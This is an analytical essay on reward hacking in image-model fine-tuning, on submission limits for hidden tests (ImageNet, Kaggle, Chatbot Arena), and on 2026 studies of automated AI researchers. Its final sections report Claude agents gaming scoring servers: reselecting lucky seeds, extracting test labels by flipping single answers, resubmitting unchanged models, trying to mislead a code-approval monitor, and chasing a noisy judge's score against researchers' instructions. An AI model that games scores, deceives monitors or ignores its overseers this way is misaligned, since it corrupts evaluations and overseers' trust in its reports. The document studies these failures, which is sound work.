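*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole sampler as one differentiable function of the network's weights. Its method, DRaFT, calculates how the predictor's score changes with each pixel, then works backwards through the denoising steps to find how each weight affected those pixels. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the predictor's gradient contains 786,432 numbers, while DDPO would get a single score for the same image.

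The main obstacle to training with the predictor's gradient is memory. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the obvious implementation would need about a terabyte for one image at a time. Its method, AlignProp, halves that by training a small set of added weights instead of the full network. It also recalculates intermediate results as needed instead of storing them, which brings the total down to 15 gigabytes.

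Two papers found that using the gradient from every step harms training, but they disagree about the best way to use the gradient instead. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients exploded during backpropagation. On HPSv2, where the untrained model scored 0.270, backpropagating through all 50 steps gave 0.303, while backpropagating through only the last step gave 0.347. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that full backpropagation made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts. They instead backpropagated through a random number of steps, which did much better in their tests than using the last step alone.

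### How much faster the gradient is

Clark and colleagues state that DRaFT maximizes LAION aesthetic scores "> 200× faster" than the algorithms of Black and colleagues, which include DDPO. The published DDPO results for this predictor came from faulty code, so Clark and colleagues obtained corrected results from DDPO's developers. In the corrected run, DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries to the predictor. If the factor of 200 refers to queries, DRaFT reached the same score with fewer than 250.

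Prabhudesai and colleagues describe AlignProp as "25 times more data-efficient than DDPO". When they ran both methods on the same four graphics processors, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. They call this a 25-fold acceleration, though their times imply a factor closer to 29. Their HPSv2 scores appear to be on a scale ten times that of Clark and colleagues.

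After 100 passes through the training prompts, the average scores were:

| | Untrained model | DDPO | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score, training prompts | 5.73 | 7.18 | 8.94 |
| Aesthetic score, new prompts | 5.64 | 6.82 | 8.71 |
| HPSv2, training prompts | 2.74 | 2.87 | 3.30 |
| HPSv2, new prompts | 2.86 | 2.93 | 3.32 |

The table shows how much the speed factor depends on the target score. Reaching a score of 2.8 takes less than half of DDPO's gain on the training prompts and about a tenth of AlignProp's. A target of 3.3 has no speed factor because DDPO fell far short of it. Both factors come from the developers of the faster methods, who had more reason to tune their own method than the baseline.

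People also preferred AlignProp's images in 500 paired comparisons of image quality, choosing them over DDPO's 82% of the time and over the untrained model's 79% of the time. At least some of the extra score was therefore real improvement, so a developer who withholds the gradient slows down useful training as well as exploitation of the predictor.

### The methods that replaced them

Gradient-free training has grown since then despite its inefficiency. Many newer generators use flow matching, which turns noise into a picture along a fixed path with no randomness after the start, so a method like DDPO has no random choices to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding noise at each step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same, and then applying GRPO. *DanceGRPO* (2025) applied GRPO to both diffusion and flow models, and to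 video as well as still images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes "explosive growth" in this line of research since mid-2025. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from Black and colleagues' idea of denoising as a series of decisions.

These methods are popular partly because they work with any score. Liu and colleagues trained one model on a programmed check of whether images contained the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The model's accuracy rose from 63% to 95%.

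Other researchers kept using the gradient. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that on FLUX, a large flow model, gradient methods changed the images noticeably within 30 training steps, while GRPO needed more than 100 for comparable results. This gap can't be compared directly with the much larger one from 2023, because it is measured in steps rather than queries. The gap in queries is probably wider, since a GRPO step scores a whole group of images for each prompt, while the paper's own method needs only one image per update.

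Developers can also use the gradient without training anything. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes methods that use the gradient to adjust part of the model's input, such as the starting noise, during image generation. Clark and colleagues tried an early method of this kind and found that it made generation about 60 times slower. As with best-of-n, the generator learns nothing about the predictor.

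### What overoptimization looked like

DDPO turned a model that made naturalistic pictures of animals into one that made artistic drawings, roughly as one would expect from a predictor whose top-rated examples were artworks. Black and colleagues also used a vision-language model to judge whether pictures showed the requested number of animals. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image had the text "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. When they trained on another preference predictor, ImageReward, the aesthetic score for one of four prompts began to fall within 25,000 queries. They considered the decline neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

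With DRaFT, the images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of a single high-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues randomly disabled up to 95% of the connections in the aesthetic predictor, but the images still collapsed. Rewarding differences between images produced more variety but lower aesthetic scores and overly stylized pictures.

DDPO changed the style and found loopholes, while DRaFT destroyed variety, but these runs had not gone equally far. Gradient-free training also destroys variety when developers push it hard enough. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the outputs converged on one style, and different random starting points gave almost identical pictures. The average aesthetic score still rose from 5.39 to 6.15, and a separate measure of image quality rose slightly. These predictors score one image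 at a time, so their scores don't reflect how similar the images are to each other.

Both groups tried a reward for images that are hard to compress, which is the closest thing to a matched case. DDPO's images became high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. DRaFT's images took on strong high-frequency texture and lost much of their content, and one showed an octopus with more than eight arms. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls the loss of recognizable content "semantic collapse" and the loss of variety "diversity collapse", and cites both Black and colleagues and Clark and colleagues for these effects.

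The objective explains much of the similarity. The e^(r/β) formula for the best policy under a KL penalty holds for images too, however the developer estimates the gradient. Suppose two images were equally likely before training, their scores differ by 0.2, and β is 0.02. At the optimum, the higher-scoring image is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the other. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why GRPO loses variety.

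### Whether the gradient adds a danger of its own

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to the predictor's gradient are more prone to reward hacking. *ReDiF* (2025) gives a plausible mechanism. A gradient method follows the gradient exactly for each image, including in directions that raise the score without improving the picture, while a gradient-free method follows it only on average, after the sampler's noise has smoothed it.

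A one-dimensional example shows how strong the smoothing can be. Let the predictor's score be x + 0.1 sin(100x), where x is true quality and the sine term is a ripple of error. The exact slope is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which ranges from −9 to 11 mostly because of the ripple. If the sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging over that noise multiplies the ripple by e^(−12.5), or about four millionths, and the slope of the averaged score is almost exactly 1. The ripple can add only 0.1 to the score here, but an image has hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and such errors could add up across them.

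This would be a difference in kind, since smoothing hides narrow errors from the gradient-free method however long it runs. It doesn't hide broad errors, such as a general preference for one style, which stand out in the published failures. The contrast is also weaker than it looks because, as *ReDiF* points out, the two approaches estimate the same gradient on average if they use the same noisy sampler. Clark and colleagues used a sampler that adds no noise after the start, so they had less smoothing, though training one set of weights on many images probably smooths out some of the narrow errors anyway. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches at the same predictor score with everything else held equal, which would be needed to settle the matter.

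Penalizing drift reduced these failures more than withholding the gradient did. In Liu and colleagues' object-placement task, accuracy reached 95% with or without the KL penalty, but the image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. On PickScore, the penalty preserved variety and reduced a gain of 1.7 points by only 0.1. Training took longer with the penalty, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking. They concluded that the penalty was not equivalent to stopping training early, whereas Gao and colleagues had found the two very similar for language models. *PAST* (2026) describes reward hacking in diffusion models trained by reinforcement learning as unresolved.

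### What a developer gains by withholding the gradient

Withholding the gradient raises the number of queries needed to reach a given score, by a factor of somewhere between 25 and 200 in the 2023 experiments. On Clark and colleagues' figures, a trainer needs fewer than 250 queries to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4 with the gradient and 50,000 without it. Withholding the gradient would keep a trainer limited to 1,000 queries well short of that score, but a trainer with no limit would only need a longer run. Black and colleagues needed about four hours on a cluster of Google's AI chips to generate and train on 50,000 images.

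Even a strict limit on queries to a predictor doesn't help much if the trainer can get a useful gradient elsewhere. Clark and colleagues trained a model on PickScore's gradient and then tested it on HPSv2, which they hadn't used in training. The HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain they got by using HPSv2's own gradient. Some of the increase was presumably real improvement that any good predictor would reward. But both predictors are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so they may also share some mistakes.

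## Submission limits on hidden tests: ImageNet, Kaggle and Chatbot Arena

Organizers of machine-learning contests have limited queries for well over a decade, and their experience is the best available evidence on what a query budget achieves. In a typical contest, the organizers publish test cases and keep the correct answers secret. Each team runs its model on the cases, submits the results and gets back a score, which reveals a little about the hidden answers. With enough scores, a team can fit its model to those particular cases without making it any better on new ones, which is called overfitting to the test. An approval predictor's verdicts reveal information in much the same way.

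### Thirty accounts and one team

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its yearly challenge compared programs that recognize what a photograph shows. The rules allowed two submissions a week to the test server. On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had evaded this limit by creating several accounts, and on 2 June it identified the group as a team from the Chinese company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 within five days in March.

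Two submissions a week would have come to about 48 over that period, so the team made at least four times as many as it was allowed. But 30 accounts with two submissions each would allow 60 a week, so a server that applied the limit to each account rather than each team could have accepted even the burst in March. The organizers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, five and a half months after they began.

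The organizers said a team could use the extra submissions to enter many nearly identical models and keep whichever scored best, for a small gain that might still matter in a close contest. They said it could also use the scores to choose which methods to develop next, so that the test data shaped its research.

The ImageNet organizers told Baidu's team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it to stay away from the server and the challenge for 12 months. The team apologized for what it called a mistake. Baidu then held its own inquiry, which found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the submission limit (AIwire, 2015). The company let a senior scientist go.

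### How many answers a hidden test can give

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a limit on how much harm the answers from a hidden test can do, using only a counting argument.

A team may settle on its model before seeing any score. If the *n* hidden cases are a random sample, the chance that the model's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is then at most 2e^(−2ε²n), by Hoeffding's inequality. For 10,000 cases and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this limit is 2e^(−50), or about 4 in 10²².

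Now let the team choose its final model after seeing answers that amount to *k* bits. There are at most 2^k different sets of answers it could have seen, and for any given strategy each set leads to one final model. Each of those models has at most the original chance of getting a misleading score, so adding up the chances gives

chance of being misled ≤ 2^k · 2e^(−2ε²n)

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit. In the example, 70 such answers raise the limit to 46%, and 72 raise it above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. Exact scores raise it much faster, because a score on 10,000 cases can take 10,001 values and so carries up to 13.3 bits. The limit is about 4% after five exact scores and above 100% after six. By contrast, a team that listed all its models in advance could test more than 10²⁰ of them before the limit reached 5%.

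The number of bits a test can safely reveal is proportional to the number of hidden cases and to the square of the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from 5 points to 1 therefore takes 25 times as many cases, or 250,000, for the same 70 answers.

The worst-case guarantee runs out at these figures, but a test won't necessarily fail there. The calculation assumes that every possible set of answers leads to a different model, and that no two of those models would be misled by the same unlucky sample. Real teams come nowhere near this worst case. In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 hidden cases with 10,000 attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so no model could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst checked every attribute against the hidden cases, kept those that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the hidden data, and combined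 the 500 strongest into a model that scored over 63% on the hidden cases. It took 10,000 exact answers to produce that 13-point error, although the guarantee had run out after about five.

### Scoreboards that give away less

Someone who deliberately exploits the scores can do damage sooner. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team with no model can attack a yes/no test. The team submits random guesses, keeps every set that scores 50% or better, and takes a majority vote among the kept sets on each case. The kept sets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final submission's score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount that grows roughly as √(k/n), for *k* submissions and *n* hidden cases.

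By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions against 4,000 hidden cases would yield a set of guesses that scores about 61% on those cases but is worthless on any others. At two submissions a week, one account would need nearly ten years to do this, but a team with 30 accounts could do it in 17 weeks.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each new submission's score with the best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it on the scoreboard, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the team learns only that it hasn't improved enough.

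This works because a score can't keep improving by a fixed margin. With a margin of 5 points, there are only about 20 steps between the worst possible score and the best. A complete record of what the team has learned consists of which submissions set a new best and what those scores were. For a margin η and *t* submissions, that record takes at most

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η) bits

With 10,000 hidden cases and a 5-point margin, the counting bound then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the reported best score is within about 16 points of the best submission's true accuracy after 1,000 submissions, and within about 19 points after a million. The guarantee is loose, but it weakens only slightly as the number of submissions grows. For k submissions and n hidden cases, if the organizers choose the margin well, the worst-case error grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n. Blum and Hardt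 also proved that no scoreboard can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than the square root of log(k)/n, so the Ladder leaves some room for improvement.

A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin produced almost the same rankings as the ordinary scoreboard on 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest. The differences were not statistically significant, so honest teams would have lost very little under it.

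The Ladder alone does not prevent cheating with multiple accounts, as Baidu did. If each team has its own Ladder, the guarantee depends on each team having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so if one party has 30 accounts, the test set must be about 30 times as large. Blum and Hardt offered an alternative that uses one Ladder for each place in the ranking and assumes nothing about who owns which account.

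Dwork and colleagues proposed a different method, called Thresholdout. An analyst with their own training data asks for a figure, such as a model's accuracy. The software computes it on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two results roughly agree, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have worked out alone. If they disagree, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. After a set number of disagreements, it stops answering. The software also adds noise when it checks whether the results agree, so that no single hidden case has much influence on what the analyst sees.

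In return, if the hidden set is large enough for the budget, all the answers will, with high probability, be within a chosen tolerance of the truth. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the analyst can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the model's accuracy, although Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires.

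A screen that only passes or fails candidates can limit what it reveals in the same way. Suppose it answers up to 1,000 queries and shuts down after its eighth pass. There are fewer than 2⁶⁵ possible records of its verdicts, so together they reveal less than 65 bits. In the 10,000-case example, the chance of being misled stays below 1%. If the screen passed half the candidates, each verdict would reveal nearly one bit, and the guarantee would no longer hold after about 70 verdicts.

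### Why Kaggle's contestants overfitted so little

Kaggle hosts machine-learning contests, many with prize money. It randomly divides each contest's test cases into a public part and a private part. Teams see only their scores on the public part until the contest closes, and the private part then determines the winner. Comparing a team's two scores shows how misleading the public one was.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made this comparison for 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, which were the most likely to be fitted to the public cases, overfitting typically accounted for less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. A handful of contests had much larger gaps, but most of those had very small test sets, and at least one had not split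 its cases at random. One of the contests with a small test set had a public set of 90 cases, and another had taken about 4,000 cases from only seven people. For contests scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

There was some overfitting. In several contests, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would explain, especially for the best submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

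Among the contests scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247, tested on 249,344 public cases. If the teams had chosen all those submissions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would put every public score within about half a percentage point of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The actual results looked much as they would have in that case, with public and private scores differing by roughly as much as a random split would produce.

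Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason, which is that contestants may follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily. If they use the scoreboard mainly to see whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, they ignore most of the information in each score, so that information can't mislead them.

Chance also produces smaller score differences between similar submissions. If two models give the same answers on 99% of 10,000 cases, only the remaining 100 can separate their scores. The standard deviation of the difference due to chance is then at most 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for two sets of random guesses. Roelofs and colleagues thought that many contestants had built similar models with the same standard software.

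Contestants also had little reason to attack the public scoreboard, since the private cases decided the prizes. Baidu's team, by contrast, published the scores it got from the test server.

Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limits on reusing a test make results more reliable. Their evidence can't settle that, because Kaggle was already limiting how often teams could submit. It does show that contestants who submit thousands of models in good faith, against a large hidden test, don't usually come close to the worst case of overfitting. An algorithm that optimizes directly against the score is more likely to overfit than these contestants were.

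### Rationing people's votes

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models using visitors' votes instead of hidden answers. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to calculate the scores used for the ranking. Human approval is the scarce resource because each vote takes somebody's time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using records of about 2 million votes. It found that some companies privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory tested any. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

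To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them in the ranking. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the difference. But a company that published only the higher score could make its model look better than it is. If those were 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

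The paper's simulation of this effect is less reliable. In one place it puts the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. In the response's own simulation, the scores of 50 identical versions differed negligibly.

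LMArena defended its policy in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in, and promised to state openly that any company may test several versions. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena would mark its score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. According to The Decoder, LMArena also stressed that the ranking includes only the model a company finally releases.

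The operators' reply disappointed the software developer Simon Willison because a company could still submit dozens of models, publish the highest-scoring one and quietly withdraw the others. He thought this encouraged companies to game the ranking.

Fresh votes reduce the error from luck. If a version's early score was 20 points too high by chance, adding an equal number of new votes would halve the error on average. Fresh votes don't help when a version won because voters like its style, since new voters will probably like it too. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the ranking is for. If the aim is to measure preference, a company that picks the version people prefer has done well, but it may have learned little about which version gives better answers.

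Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version.

Arena, as the site is now called, has since made its rules on this kind of substitution stricter. Its policy, last updated in April 2026, requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the tested model off the ranking until it can test the released one. But companies can still test several versions, and Arena shares the results with them privately, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published and a cap on private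 versions, for example three at a time for each company. Such a cap would give each party a budget, which ImageNet lacked.

Private testing also gives a company more data. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions of a model instead of one, the share of user prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure how much this data helps, they fine-tuned models with a fixed training budget and varied the share of Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but performance on other tasks improved little. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the questions Arena visitors ask rather than from learning how they vote. In either case, the company keeps the benefit after its access to the site ends.

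### From hidden tests to approval predictors

A tight cap would stop most of the direct training that earlier experiments relied on. Black and colleagues' image generator needed 50,000 scores to reach its target, and Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategies used 3,000. At ImageNet's limit of two a week, collecting 50,000 scores would take about 480 years and collecting 3,000 would take about 29. With 30 accounts, however, collecting 3,000 would take only 50 weeks. A developer who relies on a cap therefore has to know who is behind each query, including whether another AI system is querying the predictor for the screened system.

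The cap does less to stop a party from training its own copy of the predictor on the verdicts. Copies of Gao and colleagues' gold model started to become useful at around 2,000 comparisons, and the Arena's private testing could have supplied that many. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* let companies have up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model, so if each of Meta's 27 versions had drawn just 1,000 votes, Meta could have received 5,400 comparisons. Visitors' votes are noisier than a gold model's verdicts, so a company might need more of them, but it would already have plenty of other data about what people like.

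Even a submission limit low enough to prevent copying gives a weaker guarantee for an approval predictor than for a contest. In a contest the hidden answers are correct, so the only danger is that a model fits the particular sample. More test cases reduce that danger, and with enough of them the score would equal true accuracy. An approval predictor can be wrong about whole classes of candidates, and testing more candidates would make the average of its predictions more precise without correcting those errors.

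The counting bound still covers the predictor's mistakes that depend on accidents of its training. Suppose a system with no information about a particular predictor has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad design that the predictor approves because of such an accident. Ten yes/no verdicts raise that chance to at most about one in a thousand, and after 20 the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is of little use against mistakes that any predictor trained on similar data would make, such as favouring long answers. If a system has a one-in-ten chance of exploiting one of those mistakes before it receives any verdicts, the bound guarantees nothing after four, and allowing no verdicts still leaves the one-in-ten chance.

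## Automated researchers and a remote scoring server, 2026

Kaggle's contestants had little to gain from attacking the public scoreboard, but an AI agent told to raise a score can spend all day attacking it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of such agents a research problem and kept the correct answers on a separate server. The study contains a rare direct observation of how AI agents behave under a query budget.

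### The task and the score

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a model with a less capable one as its teacher. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student predicted which of two chatbot answers was preferred. The agents were therefore trying to build a small approval predictor, although the server scored their work against fixed labels.

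The server's score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches if it learns from correct labels instead of the teacher's. Suppose the test has 1,000 pairs of answers, the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% right then has a PGR of 0.75, and each further correct answer adds 0.005.

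Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own sandbox, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels for the training and test data. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training examples. The agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. To test an idea, an agent sent a student's predictions to the server and got back a PGR. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

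Much of the work was real research. One method that scored 0.93 finished training with evolution strategies, rewarding the student for giving the same confident verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. That reward needs no labels. The agents used the server's scores when deciding which ideas and which trained students to keep.

### What the scores gave away

A random seed determines the randomly chosen details of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method produces a slightly different student with each seed. In the most extreme case Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained students with many seeds, kept the one with the highest score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

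Some of the winner's lead is luck on the particular test cases. If a student's accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, the best of 100 seeds will score about 2.5 points too high on average. In the invented example, that adds 0.125 to the PGR without any improvement in the method. Companies that tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena could gain in the same way.

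Agents also extracted individual test labels, which the server never shows. An agent that already has a score for one set of predictions can change its answer on a single pair and submit again. The other answers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from that pair. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was.

A label gives an agent at most one bit of information, and less if the agent could already guess it. If the agent's answer has a 50% chance of being right, learning the label gives it a full bit and, on average, half an extra correct answer, but at 99% it gains only 0.08 bits and a hundredth of an answer. Wen and colleagues found that agents estimated how uncertain they were about each test case and used their comparisons on the five they were least sure of.

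Learning five labels doesn't change the score on a large test much. In the invented example, correcting five coin-flip answers would add 2.5 correct answers on average and raise PGR by about 0.013, a tenth of the gain from 100 seeds. But with 1,000 comparisons, an agent could learn every label and submit perfect answers. The formula would then give a PGR of 2, which is probably high enough for someone to notice.

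Other tricks made little or no use of the server. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs worked, agents ran the programs. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

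### Capping the submissions

Wen and colleagues report that capping submissions suppressed the lucky-seed and label-extraction hacks only when the cap was very tight, such as about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks.

Even if ImageNet's weekly limit applied to each agent, nine agents could together make more submissions in one week than the number that worked here. These agents also shared a forum, so anything one learned from the server could reach the other eight. A useful cap would therefore have to cover the whole team.

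Wen and colleagues report the finding in two sentences, without supporting data. They don't say which caps they tried, how many runs they did with each, how often agents cheated under each, or whether the cap applied to each agent or to the team. They also don't say how much honest progress the agents made with 10 submissions. The finding is best read as an observation by people who had watched many runs, and finding a precise threshold would need a proper experiment.

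The statistics of luck still make it plausible. With the 1-point standard deviation used above, the best of 1,000 seeds scores about 3.2 points too high on average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 10 about 1.5. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore only roughly halves the gain from luck. A very tight cap probably works for a different reason, which is that an agent with 10 submissions needs them all to find out which of its ideas are good.

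A smaller example comes from a reader's comment on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about similar experiments at Arcadia Impact. The commenter asked a Claude agent to write an algorithm that redraws images as polygons, and required it to make 20 submissions to a scoring server. The commenter told the agent that the true goal was the score on a separate hidden test. The agent still used its last 13 submissions to try different random seeds for the same algorithm, which could raise the visible score but was a poor way to improve the hidden one. This was a single run, but it suggests that agents may optimize a visible score even when told that a different one counts.

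### Data the agents had never been scored on

Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on separate datasets. They applied two methods that agents had developed on the chat task to mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human-tuned baseline for code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on what the student could already do without training, which was much less for code.

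The best method's 0.94 on mathematics is good evidence that it contained a real idea, because a random seed that happened to do well on the chat test has no particular reason to do well on mathematics, and stolen chat labels are useless there. This check requires new data that differs enough from the original. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on harder questions from similar sources, because those questions had the same patterns.

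The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the study, it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. They tested only one method, once, so it is unclear whether it failed because the agents had overfitted the server's test or because they had found something that works only on small models.

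### Submitting a model instead of its answers

A follow-up in August 2026 changed what the agents could send to the server. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator ran it on three to five benchmarks and returned only overall scores. The agents never saw the test questions. Because they no longer supplied the answers themselves, they could not flip a single answer and compare the scores.

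As further safeguards, the researchers withheld one benchmark for each behaviour and stored its data under a separate user account so that the agents couldn't read it. An AI monitor had to approve each method's code before it ran, and agents had to write up a method before seeing its results. The main score was a geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero, however well it did on the others.

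For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the withheld scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores were no longer independent evidence for the chosen methods. They ran a fresh test with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations and another grades how the tested model behaves. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. But the improvement did not generalize when agents worked on only one benchmark.

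After the runs, AI monitors read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for attempted cheating. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, ranked among the top three methods for its behaviour, and the researchers did not select it.

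Changing the submission format stopped agents from extracting labels one at a time, but they could still exploit luck, which requires only that scores vary between attempts. Honest searching has the same problem to a lesser degree. Chen and colleagues point out that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is, even if nobody cheats.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and the April study gives no rate to compare it with. The main reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its intentions in its reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

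### Replacing the answer key with a predictor

The trick of changing one answer is designed for a server that reports totals. It is unnecessary with an approval predictor that judges candidates one at a time, because the predictor gives each verdict directly. But it would work against a developer who tried to hide individual verdicts by releasing only the exact average for a batch. Replacing one candidate and comparing the averages would reveal the difference between the old and new candidates' scores.

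A stolen label is correct but helps with only one test case, whereas a predictor's verdict, even if it is wrong, helps an agent learn how the predictor will treat similar candidates and so how to exploit it. This makes the agents' habit of asking about the cases they were least sure of more dangerous. Suppose a predictor rejects reports above some secret length between 0 and 1,000 words. Ten test reports with evenly spaced lengths, chosen in advance, would narrow the limit down to a range of about 90 words. An agent that chooses each length after seeing the last verdict can halve the range every time, narrowing it to about one word after ten verdicts. Aouad and colleagues left this case for future work.

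Resubmitting a rejected candidate unchanged can work only if the predictor's verdict on the same candidate can vary. Many AI judges give varying scores. If such a judge has a 2% chance of passing a certain bad candidate on each attempt, the candidate has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 50 attempts. Storing the first verdict would stop exact repeats from working, but an agent could make small changes to the wording and try again.

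Agents at Arcadia Impact did much the same with an AI judge. Their task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. They worked out how the judges scored, decided that the scores were noisy, and began submitting the same text repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told them to stop chasing the score, with little success. A second set of agents, running a different Claude model, behaved the same way. One of them returned to real research after a restart, then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to chasing the score. The researchers caution that asking for a one-sided argument may have encouraged this behavior.

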